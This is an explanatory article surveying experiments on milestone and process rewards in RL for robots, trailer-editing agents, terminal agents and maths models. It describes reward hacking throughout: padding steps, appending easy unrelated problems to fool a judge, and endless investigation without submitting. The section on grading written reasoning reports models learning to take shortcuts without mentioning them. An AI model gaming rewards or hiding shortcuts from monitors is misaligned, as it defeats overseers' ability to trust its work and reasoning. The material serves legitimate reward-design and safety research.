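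A robot can get its gripper into position and still drop the straw. The earlier check rewards that attempt as much as a successful grasp, so the reward is a less reliable sign of whether the subtask worked. The equivalent on the licence form would be rewarding the agent for opening the upload window instead of uploading the document.

Delaying milestone rewards can also impair learning. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained teams of agents to cross a grid in which one agent must block a laser beam so that the others can pass. Each agent earned a reward the first time it crossed each laser, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. Every version had the same number of rewards, but the shorter the delay, the better the agents learned. Each version had 30 training runs, so an unlucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

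Because the experiment used potential-based shaping, the delay gave the agents no incentive to do anything other than reach the exit. It lowered success only by making the task harder to learn, so a drop in success after a change in milestones is not, on its own, evidence of gaming.

The timing of milestone rewards matters only if the training method uses it. With StructRL's rewards, policies trained with GRPO reached 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for PPO. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because GRPO adds up all the rewards in a rollout, which discards the information about when the robot earned them.

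### Total reward and the size of each milestone

StructRL's speed formula compares the robot's time with the demonstrators' time for the same step. A step done at the demonstrators' pace therefore earns 0.3, whether the robot moves its gripper a few centimetres or carries a bowl across the kitchen. Splitting one movement into ten checks multiplies its reward by about ten, as splitting the licence form into more checkpoints did.

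The inequality given earlier implies that, with five milestones, collecting another tenth of the milestone reward increases a policy's expected return as much as a 7.5-point rise in its success rate. With 52 milestones, the equivalent rise is 78 points.

The second experiment tested the effect of the total milestone reward. Yin and colleagues kept all 14 milestone checks per task but capped the milestone reward that a robot could collect in one rollout. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, recovering 3.6 of the 6.3 percentage points lost between the peak at five milestones and the uncapped version with 14. They do not report the size of the cap. The remaining 2.7-point loss may be due to the kind of milestone, since many of the 14 reward partial movements.

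Hu and colleagues avoid the problem in their computer tasks by making the weights of all the intermediate steps add up to 1. Complete progress earns a quarter of the reward for passing. Dividing a task into more steps therefore changes how the progress reward is distributed, but not its total.

Yin and colleagues also varied the size of each reward, keeping an average of 2.4 milestones per task and a reward of 2 for finishing:

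| β (upper limit on each milestone's reward) | Total milestone reward at the demonstrators' pace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 40.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 49.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 49.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 46.5% |

Very small rewards did no better than none. Very large ones reduced success a little, but the robot still did much better than with outcome reward alone, even when the milestone rewards added up to more than the reward for finishing. A few large rewards had nearly the same effect as many small ones of similar total value, since ten milestones at the usual size gave 46.6% success. This pattern did not hold at low totals. One milestone at the usual size, worth 0.3, gave 45.9% success, almost six points more than 2.4 small milestones worth 0.24 in total. With one training run per setting, that difference could be due to chance.

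Finer rewards are not always worse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards on LIBERO-Long in *AtomicRL*, using a weaker starting policy. Under ordinary PPO, success was 78.2% with outcome reward alone, 80.2% with a reward for each subtask and 81.8% with a reward for progress within subtasks. They then changed how PPO assigns credit, so that failure in a later subtask counted less against the actions that had completed earlier ones. Success rose to 87.8%, 89.4% and 89.0%, respectively. Each score comes from about 500 attempts, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the change in credit assignment raised success by 7 to 10 points with each reward.

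### Who writes and checks the milestones

When Yin and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.8 to write the milestones, success fell from 49.1% to 45.7%. It fell most on the longest tasks, from 37.6% to 31.2%, but rose slightly on medium-length tasks. Training with the smaller model's milestones still led to higher success than training with outcome reward alone.

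*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a smaller difference for agents that operate phone apps. The average success rate over two benchmarks was 42.0% with fixed, human-written milestones and 41.0% with fixed milestones from a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent had scored 35.1% before training.

Comparing one reward function from each of two writers can mislead, because the same model may write good rewards on one attempt and bad ones on the next. In their study of reward functions written by language models, Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten reward functions for a grid task in which an agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. The resulting agents averaged 58.3% success with a standard deviation of 47 points, so some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Retraining with the same function gave nearly the same result each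 time.

One of the bad functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time. With outcome reward alone, it reached the goal 2.3% of the time, so even this obvious reward hacking did no worse than having no intermediate reward. On three of the nine grid tasks, however, the language model's rewards lowered average success below that of outcome reward alone. In the clearest case, a short route past lava, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%.

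StructRL's checks are also unusually reliable because the simulator provides every object's position, which a physical robot would have to work out from its cameras. Yin and colleagues compared their checks with Robometer, a model that estimates progress from video and was trained on a million robot attempts, including some at the LIBERO-Long tasks. In the Robometer runs, the robot received a small penalty for each chunk before success, so it could not gain by prolonging an attempt. The penalty shrank as Robometer's estimate of its progress rose.

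The Robometer and StructRL rewards were matched in overall scale. Robometer raised success on LIBERO-Long from 90.6% to 94.2% with GR00T-N1.5 and from 90.6% to 93.0% with a second robot model, while StructRL reached 96.6% and 96.2%. The differences between the two methods amount to 12 and 16 attempts out of 500. These results favour exact checks, but the rewards also differed in form, since StructRL rewarded completed events and Robometer's reward changed with every chunk.

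### Robots that stopped moving

In some rollouts, Yin and colleagues' robots collected milestone rewards and then stayed idle until time ran out. Giving larger rewards for reaching milestones sooner does not prevent this. The next milestone's reward shrinks while the robot waits, but it never becomes a penalty, and the robot keeps the rewards it has already collected. Once the robot has collected every milestone reward, waiting no longer reduces any reward, because the reward for finishing does not depend on speed.

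Training had reinforced the early part of the task, and the robot more likely stopped because its policy had not learned what to do next than because it had already been rewarded. An idle robot earns no further reward, unlike the circling boat in CoastRunners, and it could only gain by continuing to try.

Yin and colleagues did not report how often robots idled, or whether robots trained on outcome reward alone also idled. In their examples, the original model got stuck partway through a task before it had received any reward.

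The same uncertainty applies to the 37.6% success rate with 52 milestones. The policy may have learned to favour movements that earn milestone rewards over finishing the task, or the many small rewards may have obscured what mattered and slowed its learning. Plotting milestone reward against success during training would help distinguish these explanations, but Yin and colleagues published only success curves, and only for their standard version.

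Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, did track both success and total reward, on other simulated robot tasks. GPT-4o wrote code that scored the robot's progress. Training was stable when they rewarded changes in the score. When they rewarded the score itself at every step, success rose at first and then fell while total reward kept rising, which is distortion by the first of the two tests used here.

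Their robot could earn reward repeatedly by staying in a high-scoring state, whereas StructRL rewards each milestone only once, so the finding doesn't establish what happened with 52 milestones. Training the 52-milestone policy for longer would be more informative. If its success recovered, the milestones had mainly slowed its learning. If its success kept falling while its milestone reward rose, it was learning to collect milestone rewards instead of completing the task.

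## Experiments in which an AI judge scores each step

Developers can have an AI judge score an agent's steps when code can't easily check them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested such a judge on agents that edit film trailers. Code can't easily check whether an agent cut away from an actor's face at the right moment, whereas StructRL's simulator can confirm that the chicken is in the lunch box.

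### Training an agent to edit trailers

They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that can view images, for 50 updates on 716 tasks. The tasks came from 43 films and their released trailers, and a further 81 tasks from six other films served as the test. There were four types, which follow the stages of an editor's work:

- In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots that belong in a short stretch of trailer from a pool of 21 to 36.
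- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends.
- In Fine Cut, it chooses dialogue, places the music, decides how each shot joins the next and renders the finished clip.

The agent can look at frames, measure sound and run editing software for up to 100 turns. Each attempt then gets an outcome score between 0 and 1. For the first two types, code compares the agent's answer with the real trailer. Code and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both contribute to the score for Rough Cut, and the judge alone scores Fine Cut.

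A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores the individual turns. It gives +1 for a relevant new finding, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advances the task. Routine file operations and repeated checks that change nothing get 0. Errors, false claims of having checked something and persistent repetition of finished work get −1. The training software averages three such judgments for each turn and combines them with the outcome:

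A(i, t) = A_out(i) + λ × (r(i, t) − μ_t) ÷ σ_t

Here i is one of eight rollouts of the same task and t is the turn number. A_out is the usual GRPO advantage, which is the same for every turn in a rollout. The judge's score for the turn is r, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores at that turn number. The weight λ sets how much the judge's score counts. If a rollout has an outcome advantage of +1 and λ is 0.5, a turn that scores one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of +1.5, and a turn that scores one below gets +0.5. Training still reinforces the lower-scoring turn, but only a third as much.

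Zhao and colleagues compared three versions. One used outcome reward only (λ = 0), one kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and one kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates and then reduced it to zero by update 30.

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
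| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All 81 tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Tool calls per rollout | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Rollouts that hit a budget limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

(The fixed-weight score for Narrative Sequencing follows from the other scores in its column.)

### An agent that kept looking

With the fixed weight, process reward kept rising during training while outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, outcome reward on the training tasks averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. The fixed weight therefore distorted behaviour by both tests used here. On Content Selection, the trained agent scored 0.482, which is worse than the untrained agent and about what an agent would get by submitting every shot in the pool (0.478).

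The agent viewed 144 images per rollout, compared with 84 for the outcome-only agent. It also reasoned at greater length and more often wrote phrases that suggest self-correction, such as "wait" or "let me re-check". A human editor might approve of these habits, but in 44% of rollouts the agent ran out of turns or text, often while still gathering evidence. An attempt that leaves no valid answer file scores zero.

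The formula does not directly reward extra turns. The process terms at each turn number average zero, and a turn's advantage does not include the judge's scores for later turns. The pressure against finishing may instead come from comparing different kinds of turn. Suppose that at turn 30, five of the eight rollouts examine another shot, learn something relevant and score +1. The other three write their answer file, which the judge scores 0 as a routine file operation. With λ at 0.5, the process term is about +0.36 for examining the shot and −0.60 for writing the answer. Training then makes writing the answer less likely at that point, unless those three rollouts have an outcome advantage above 0.60. This is only a possible mechanism, because Zhao and colleagues did not publish the judge's scores for finishing turns.

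### Why the judge helped on the longest tasks

On Fine Cut, even the fixed weight beat outcome reward alone, by 0.239 to 0.201. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because long rollouts mix good and bad turns. Outcome reward treats them alike, which matters little if nearly all the turns are good. To measure the mixture, they had the turn judge label the untrained agent's turns and calculated

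mixing = 2 × min(good, bad) ÷ (good + bad)

A rollout with 18 good turns and 2 bad ones scores 0.2, and one with 10 of each scores 1. Fine Cut averaged 0.651, while the other types ranged from 0.297 to 0.390. A judge that can tell good turns from bad ones can therefore help more on Fine Cut.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on four task types that differ in other ways too. The model that supplied the process rewards also produced the labels, and it could not listen to audio, although most of the work in Fine Cut concerns sound.

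Another reason, suggested by the turn counts, is that a habit of investigating for 85 turns does much less harm on a task that takes that long anyway. The untrained agent took 87 turns on Fine Cut and 15 to 22 on the three shorter task types. The fixed-weight agent took about 70 turns on Content Selection and about 85 on each of the other types. Training with the judge thus made the short tasks three to six times as long and hardly changed the length of Fine Cut.

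### What sums, averages and minimums reward

Many experiments with step judges combine the scores within a rollout by adding them, averaging them or taking the lowest, and the choice of method matters even if every score is right.

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores each step on the licence form by how likely it is to be correct. Accurately rereading a finished page gets 0.95, because there is little to get wrong. Choosing the company type and uploading the documents each get 0.6, because mistakes are common there.

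| Attempt | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the form and submits: 8 steps at 0.9, 2 at 0.6 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Fills in the form and submits, plus 20 doubtful steps at 0.5 | 18.4 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Fills in the form and submits, plus 20 rereadings at 0.95 | 27.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 30 rereadings at 0.95, never submits | 28.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the judge's step scores rewards longer runs, even when the added steps are doubtful. Averaging the scores doesn't reward doubtful steps, but the average still rises when the agent adds steps that are easier than the rest. Adding steps can't raise the lowest score. All three measures still favour an agent that never submits, because it never attempts a difficult step.

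Adding an outcome reward of 1 for an accepted application can correct this. Submitting becomes the better choice once the chance of acceptance exceeds 11% if the step scores are averaged, or 35% if only the lowest counts. If the scores are summed, the outcome reward would have to exceed 20 even if acceptance were certain. With averaging, an agent that submits after 20 rereadings still earns more reward than one that just submits.

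Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on maths problems, rewarding it either for correct answers alone or for correct answers plus a process reward model's (PRM's) score for every step. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further as training continued.

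One sampled solution collected a total reward of 146. It began with sensible steps and ended with single-word steps such as "nothing", which the PRM scored at 0.13. The PRM rated these steps as poor, but each one still added to the total.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each step's score with the difference between that score and the next one. The differences cancel when summed, much as in potential-based shaping, so the total depends only on the first step's score. Accuracy recovered to 30.7%, and to 31.4% when they also capped high scores. The higher figure is less than one percentage point above the result of rewarding correct answers alone, so the PRM added little for this model even after its harmful effect was removed.

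Summing step scores can also teach a model to avoid the hard part of a problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a PRM that gave negative scores to incorrect steps. Steps that discussed the approach tended to score well, while steps that carried out the solution could be wrong and lose reward, so the model learned to describe an approach without solving the problem. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The same thing happened when they also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

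Using the lowest step score gave much better results. The worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. The model reached 49.3%, against 48.3% for training on correct answers alone, and on one benchmark it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. These scores are for the best saved version of each model, which matters because the PRM-only run also failed eventually. At around training step 270, the model began replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or giving no answer. The PRM rated these replies highly because it scored each step without taking into account whether anything followed.

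### Three ways to exploit one judge

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested several reward formulas with the same judge, so its results show how much the formula matters. The judge, a PRM, writes an explanation for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It was used to train another 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, and that model learned three different ways to exploit the reward.

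**Padding with extra steps.** In one formula, the reward was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct, and y is 1 if the judge approves the solution and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises k/n from 0.80 to 0.93 and the reward by about 0.05. The number of steps rose steadily during training. In one example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and later took 39 steps to reach the same answer. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

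Padding also appeared with a formula called Selective Advantage in runs without a penalty for extra steps. This formula reinforces only the correct steps of good solutions and penalises only the incorrect steps of bad ones. The padding arose partly because the judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so a long, bad solution received little penalty. Selective Advantage still gave the highest accuracy of the four formulas, 44.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the judge's final verdict alone.

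**Collapsing into one step.** A third formula rewarded each correct step with 1/K and each incorrect step with −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by K, because a single correct step earns the full 1. But division alone would not make one step better than ten, since ten correct steps at 0.1 each also total 1.

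The difference arises because the software normalised the rewards by subtracting the group's average step reward from each step's reward before adding up the results. Suppose a group contains a ten-step solution and a one-step solution, every step is correct, and each solution's step rewards total 1. The average over the 11 steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. After subtraction, the ten-step solution totals about −0.82 and the one-step solution about +0.82. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse into one-step solutions with another formula that subtracted an average for each step.

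When the reward was only the judge's final verdict, the model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered a question about walking speeds incorrectly and then multiplied a two-number matrix by −½, and the judge gave the whole response full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy later fell to nearly zero.

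Ordinary code fixed this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. The judge, which had been useless without this format check, then worked very well, at least for maths. A model trained on the same kind of verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the true answers.

### Wrong judgments and wrong totals

In some of these cases, the judge scored the steps wrongly. The appended matrix problem did not answer the question, and "Happy Birthday" is not a good step in a proof. In others, the judge scored each step correctly, but the formula turned those scores into a reward for never finishing. The PRM that Gao and colleagues used correctly gave "nothing" a low score, and the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was right to penalise incorrect solution steps.

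These faults need different fixes. A more accurate judge would catch the appended problem, but even a perfect judge of correctness would give high scores to 30 accurate rereadings of the licence form. A better formula can stop an agent from raising its reward by padding, but it can't correct a wrong score. StructRL's simulator checks left little room for scoring errors, yet success was lower with 52 milestones than with none.

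The video-editing agent may have benefited from both faults. Its judge reviewed ten turns at a time, with only a selection of earlier turns and at most 16 images. If the agent re-examined a shot it had first viewed 60 turns earlier, the judge might have credited it with a new discovery. The rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran the same command and got the same result three turns in a row. But many of the extra inspections may have revealed something new, in which case the judge was right to reward them and the only problem was that the agent did not stop.

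A developer could check whether the judge's scoring is at fault by having people score a sample of turns from late in training without seeing the judge's scores. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels of this kind for tool-using agents. If people agree with the judge about individual turns but the agent still fails to finish, a better judge is unlikely to solve the problem.

Longer tasks make accurate judging harder. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two attempts at a task. Even strong models had trouble distinguishing a good attempt from a plausible near miss, and their accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. The paper infers that judges are probably even less reliable when they score an attempt on its own, as they often do in training. Showing the judge only a few turns at a time avoids the long input, but then it can't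 see what the agent did earlier.

A step judge may also fail to help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several kinds of process reward, including scores from an AI judge, with three sizes of model on two datasets. None gave a useful training signal. Designing a reward for each reasoning step proved very difficult, and the signals that looked plausible differed between linear algebra and logic.

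### Reducing the judge's weight during training

Lowering λ to zero deals with both faults, because a judge with no weight can't mislead the agent, whatever the reason. In Zhao and colleagues' schedule, the weight at update u, for u between 20 and 30, was

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

It falls quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The last 20 updates used outcome reward only.

The resulting agent kept much of the behaviour the judge had encouraged. It viewed 130 images per rollout, nearly as many as the fixed-weight agent, and wrote the longest reasoning of the three. But it hit a budget limit in only 6.2% of rollouts. Its overall score was 0.447, which is 0.034 above the outcome-only agent's. About 0.030 of that gain came from Fine Cut, the task type with the longest rollouts. It did better on Narrative Sequencing too, but slightly worse on the other two types.

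Zhao and colleagues ran each version of training once and repeated only the tests. The difference between 44.1% and 0.3% of rollouts hitting a limit is too large to dismiss, but the advantage of the decaying weight over outcome reward is less certain. The same Gemini model also graded Fine Cut in training and testing, so some of the improvement there, including the outcome-only agent's, may come from learning what that model scores highly rather than from better editing.

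The timing is also hard to choose. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A developer with a new task would not know the right interval in advance, and would have to watch for the point where outcome reward stops rising while process reward keeps rising.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also moves from process to outcome reward, in this case for agents that search for information. It addresses the opposite problem, in which agents rewarded only for correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls made searches for show and ignored the results. Outcome reward therefore does not by itself prevent empty steps. *Proof-of-Use* rewards steps for properly citing evidence that the search returned, averages this reward over the steps, and gradually shifts the emphasis to the final answer. *OpenReward* (2025) instead rewards tool use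 only when the final judgment is correct.

Another option is to keep the judge but also reward correct answers as a check on it. When Cheng and colleagues added these rewards to the lowest-score method on a tenth of the problems, their 7-billion-parameter maths model reached 53.3%, their best result, and training remained stable. But in a run with a related model and doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and the PRM did not give them lower scores.

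## Reports from developers' training runs

Developers sometimes publish accounts of their own training runs, often with larger models than controlled experiments use. They rarely repeat a run with only the reward changed, because one run can take days on a large cluster. They also choose which runs to describe, and most prefer the successful ones. Verma (2026) criticises the field for this in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which focuses on failed runs on one or a few graphics cards.

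In Verma's own work, the scores of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Verma also calculates that, with this much variation, a developer would need 16 runs with each of two rewards to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between them, and about 99 with each to detect a 2-point difference. Hardly anyone runs that many, so developers' reports are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how much a particular reward contributed to it.

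### A web agent that never submits

Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a hypothetical web agent that earns a separate reward for each stage of a form, such as filling in a field or reaching the review page. The agent learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. Verma presents this as a general warning about what happens if filling in a field earns reward by itself, and reports no run, log or success rate for it.

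The warning draws on failures from Verma's own runs. In one, an agent answered questions by searching for information. Verma rewarded it for correct answers and added smaller rewards for basing answers on the retrieved text, keeping costs down and avoiding redundant searches. The agent improved on all three side rewards, but the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell. The overall training score looked healthy throughout. This is distortion by the first of the two tests used here, and Verma attributes it to the side rewards being easier to increase than accuracy.

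Removing the side rewards did not solve the problem. When Verma rewarded only the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, training collapsed and the agent called the search tool excessively. A reward given at the end can also fail, because overlap is only a proxy for correctness.

Verma got the search agent to work by gating the side rewards, so that they counted only to the extent that the answer was correct. The equivalent for the web agent would be to reward steps only in attempts that end in a successful submission. But Verma warns that a strict gate gives an agent no signal early in training, because every attempt fails and every step reward becomes zero.

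The licence form shows how severe this would be under GRPO. At a success rate of 1.5%, 89% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, that one success has an advantage of about +2.6 whether it earns 1 for finishing or 1.6 with milestone rewards included. Gated milestones can change the update only if at least two rollouts in a group succeed, which happens in about 0.6% of groups. At a success rate of 20%, about half of groups have at least two successes.

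Verma therefore recommends a strict gate only once the agent sometimes succeeds. Until then, the developer can penalise loops and invalid actions in every attempt, and reward progress when software confirms that the form contains the right values, but not when the agent merely clicks on a field. The developer would still have to withhold rewards for speed until progress or success is confirmed, since otherwise the agent could earn them by giving up early.

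### Paying for each check passed

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained a model with 122 billion parameters to do jobs in a Linux terminal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large codebase. The tasks could take more than 300 turns. Many were too hard for the model to complete at first, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given nearly all attempts at them a score of zero.

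Each task came with automated checks that the agent could not see. When an attempt ended, the software ran the checks and calculated the reward as

r = P ÷ 20

where P is the number of checks passed. The median task had 4 checks and the largest had about 35, so a complete solution could earn anything from well below 1 to about 1.75. Yang and colleagues chose the number of checks over the share because passing 10 of 20 usually takes more work than passing 2 of 4. They had designed their tasks so that each check represented a roughly similar amount of work.

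They call this a dense process reward, but by the definitions used here it is closer to an outcome reward with partial credit. The agent receives it once, at the end, based on the machine's final state. It therefore can't be rewarded twice for the same check, and it gets nothing for a check that it passes early on but fails at the end. As in the StructRL experiments, a second network, called a critic, helps with credit assignment.

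Partial credit at the end can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose a task has 20 checks and the reward is the share passed. One policy passes all of them in 40% of attempts and 8 of them in the rest, so its average reward is 0.64. Another always passes 15 and never completes the task, but its average is 0.75. An earlier version of Tencent's formula gave more protection against this because it awarded 1 for a complete solution and otherwise 0.4 times the share of checks passed. The first policy would then have averaged about 0.50 and the second 0.30.

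The agent improved a great deal, at least when it started from a model that had already learned from examples of successful attempts:

| Reward | Training tasks | Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Public set of 14,601 | Base model | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Checks passed | 37,484 synthetic tasks | Trained on examples | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Checks passed | 15,000 selected synthetic tasks | Trained on examples | 49.4% | 64.0% |

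Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 terminal tasks that the agent did not train on, and each score is the share of tasks it solved completely. The gain of 14.6 points in the last row is too large to be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, the share solved rose from 28.3% to 38.0%.

It is much less clear how much of this came from the reward. The pass-or-fail run also used different tasks, a different starting model and an untrained critic. For the harder set, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the choice of tasks or the methods they used to keep training stable. Their trial runs with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model do suggest that the tasks and reward mattered. Faster training made the critic better at predicting reward, but the agent's reward stayed flat; attempts that all score zero can't be used to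 train a critic to recognise partial progress.

In the main run, the average reward on training tasks rose from 0.25 to about 0.35 over the first 50 updates and then levelled off. Success on Terminal-Bench kept rising, from 55–57% for most of the first 60 updates to 64.0% at update 110. If the agent had been gaming the checks, reward would more likely have risen while success stalled or fell.

Yang and colleagues saw one side effect in the 27-billion-parameter runs, where attempts kept getting longer. They attribute this to the reward, since an agent can pass a few more checks by prolonging an attempt. Attempts still grew past 50 turns when they subtracted a penalty for length. The main run had no length penalty, and the average length on training tasks doubled to about 21 turns before levelling off.

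But the trained agent was slow on the benchmark, averaging 94.4 turns per task, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. On tasks the benchmark rates as hard, success rose only from 30% to 33%. On six tasks it failed to solve, the agent took 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 to 40. The video-editing agent described earlier also worked for longer when a judge scored its turns, but Tencent's agent solved more tasks as its runs grew longer. Some of the extra turns must have been useful, though it's impossible to tell how many from the averages.

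Yang and colleagues guarded against shortcuts mainly by removing tasks that allowed them. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search the tasks for leaked tests, shortcut solutions, hidden requirements and checks too weak to confirm that the agent had done the job. In one pass over 15,000 tasks, it accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and marked the rest as borderline. They then had the instructions of 6,875 tasks rewritten and audited the tasks again. So many rejections suggest that automatically generated checks need a lot of inspection before anyone uses them as rewards.

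Tencent's report also describes a set of runs in which a mismatch between two text limits caused 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its full history to fail. The agent retained only a fragment of what it had done and repeated work it had already finished. Someone reading the transcripts for reward hacking could easily mistake this repetition for an agent collecting the same reward twice.

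### Grading what the model wrote

Developers often read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts or answers, to look for shortcuts it has taken. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which the grader that influenced the model's reward could see this text. The run was not part of any production model.

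During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solutions with the features of a hack became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These figures imply that the model cut back on mentioning shortcuts much more than on taking them. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 silently and 888 with some mention. If the 26% rise in suspicious solutions reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts, it took 1,260 over the same number of attempts at the end, about 459 silently and 801 with some mention. In this example, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who judged the run by how often hacking terms appeared would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

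A model can learn to stop mentioning a shortcut without intending to hide it. On the licence form, two rollouts might both type nonsense into a required box and pass the page check, with one first writing that the check accepts any text. A grader that detects the shortcut only through that explanation penalises that rollout and not the other. The update then makes the agent less likely to write the explanation, even though both rollouts did the same thing to the form.

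This is why the case belongs with milestone gaming, although the training pressure applied to written text instead of checkpoints. If a grader penalises shortcuts, a model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer of them or by mentioning fewer of them, and a grader that relies on what the model writes can't tell the two apart. Training improves the part that the intermediate check measures, which economists call window dressing.

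The Google report includes a comparison, which is unusual for such evidence. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so grading the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. But the comparison covers only mentions, and the rise in shortcuts may have had another cause.

OpenAI accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) of some of its own models and came to a milder conclusion than Google. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative, and still aims not to grade it. The two findings are compatible if Google's run put more pressure on mentions of shortcuts than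 OpenAI's graders did.

Developers can easily expose an agent's reasoning to the training signal by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic did this in about 8% of episodes when training Claude Mythos Preview, and it was at least the company's second such incident. For a developer who uses step rewards, the same mistake could make milestone gaming harder to diagnose. If a judge scores an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, transcripts from late in training may show no sign of gaming because the agent has stopped writing down what it is doing.

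### Process reward models after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a reasoning model that it had trained largely with rewards for correct final answers. The paper lists process reward models (PRMs) among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Labels produced by models were not good enough, and people could not label steps at the scale required. DeepSeek also held that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. It still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

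The first objection matters less for agents, because each action and the environment's response together form a natural step. Judging a step is still difficult when code can't do it. The warning about reward hacking has held up well, but "inevitably" now looks too strong. In the maths experiments described earlier, a better way of combining the PRM's scores prevented an early collapse, though not a later one.

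Some developers have since based partial credit on checks that ordinary code can run, as with Tencent's agent and the StructRL robots. Google DeepMind's web-browsing agent and the video-editing agent relied instead on general-purpose language models as judges, which removes the need to collect step labels, but the steps must still be judged correctly. These published examples can't show how common process rewards are in the training of the leading commercial models.

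Verma would keep learned PRMs for tasks where the developer has neither a reliable check nor a stronger model to learn from. With a stronger model available, Verma prefers to use it as a teacher. The agent writes its own attempt, and training then compares the probability that each model gives to each possible next token. The quantity to minimise at each token is

KL = sum over tokens x of p_agent(x) × [log p_agent(x) − log p_teacher(x)]

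Suppose the agent has to choose between looking up the company type and guessing it, and we treat each option as a single token. If the agent gives the lookup a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the KL is about 1.36. It falls to zero only when the agent's probabilities match the teacher's.

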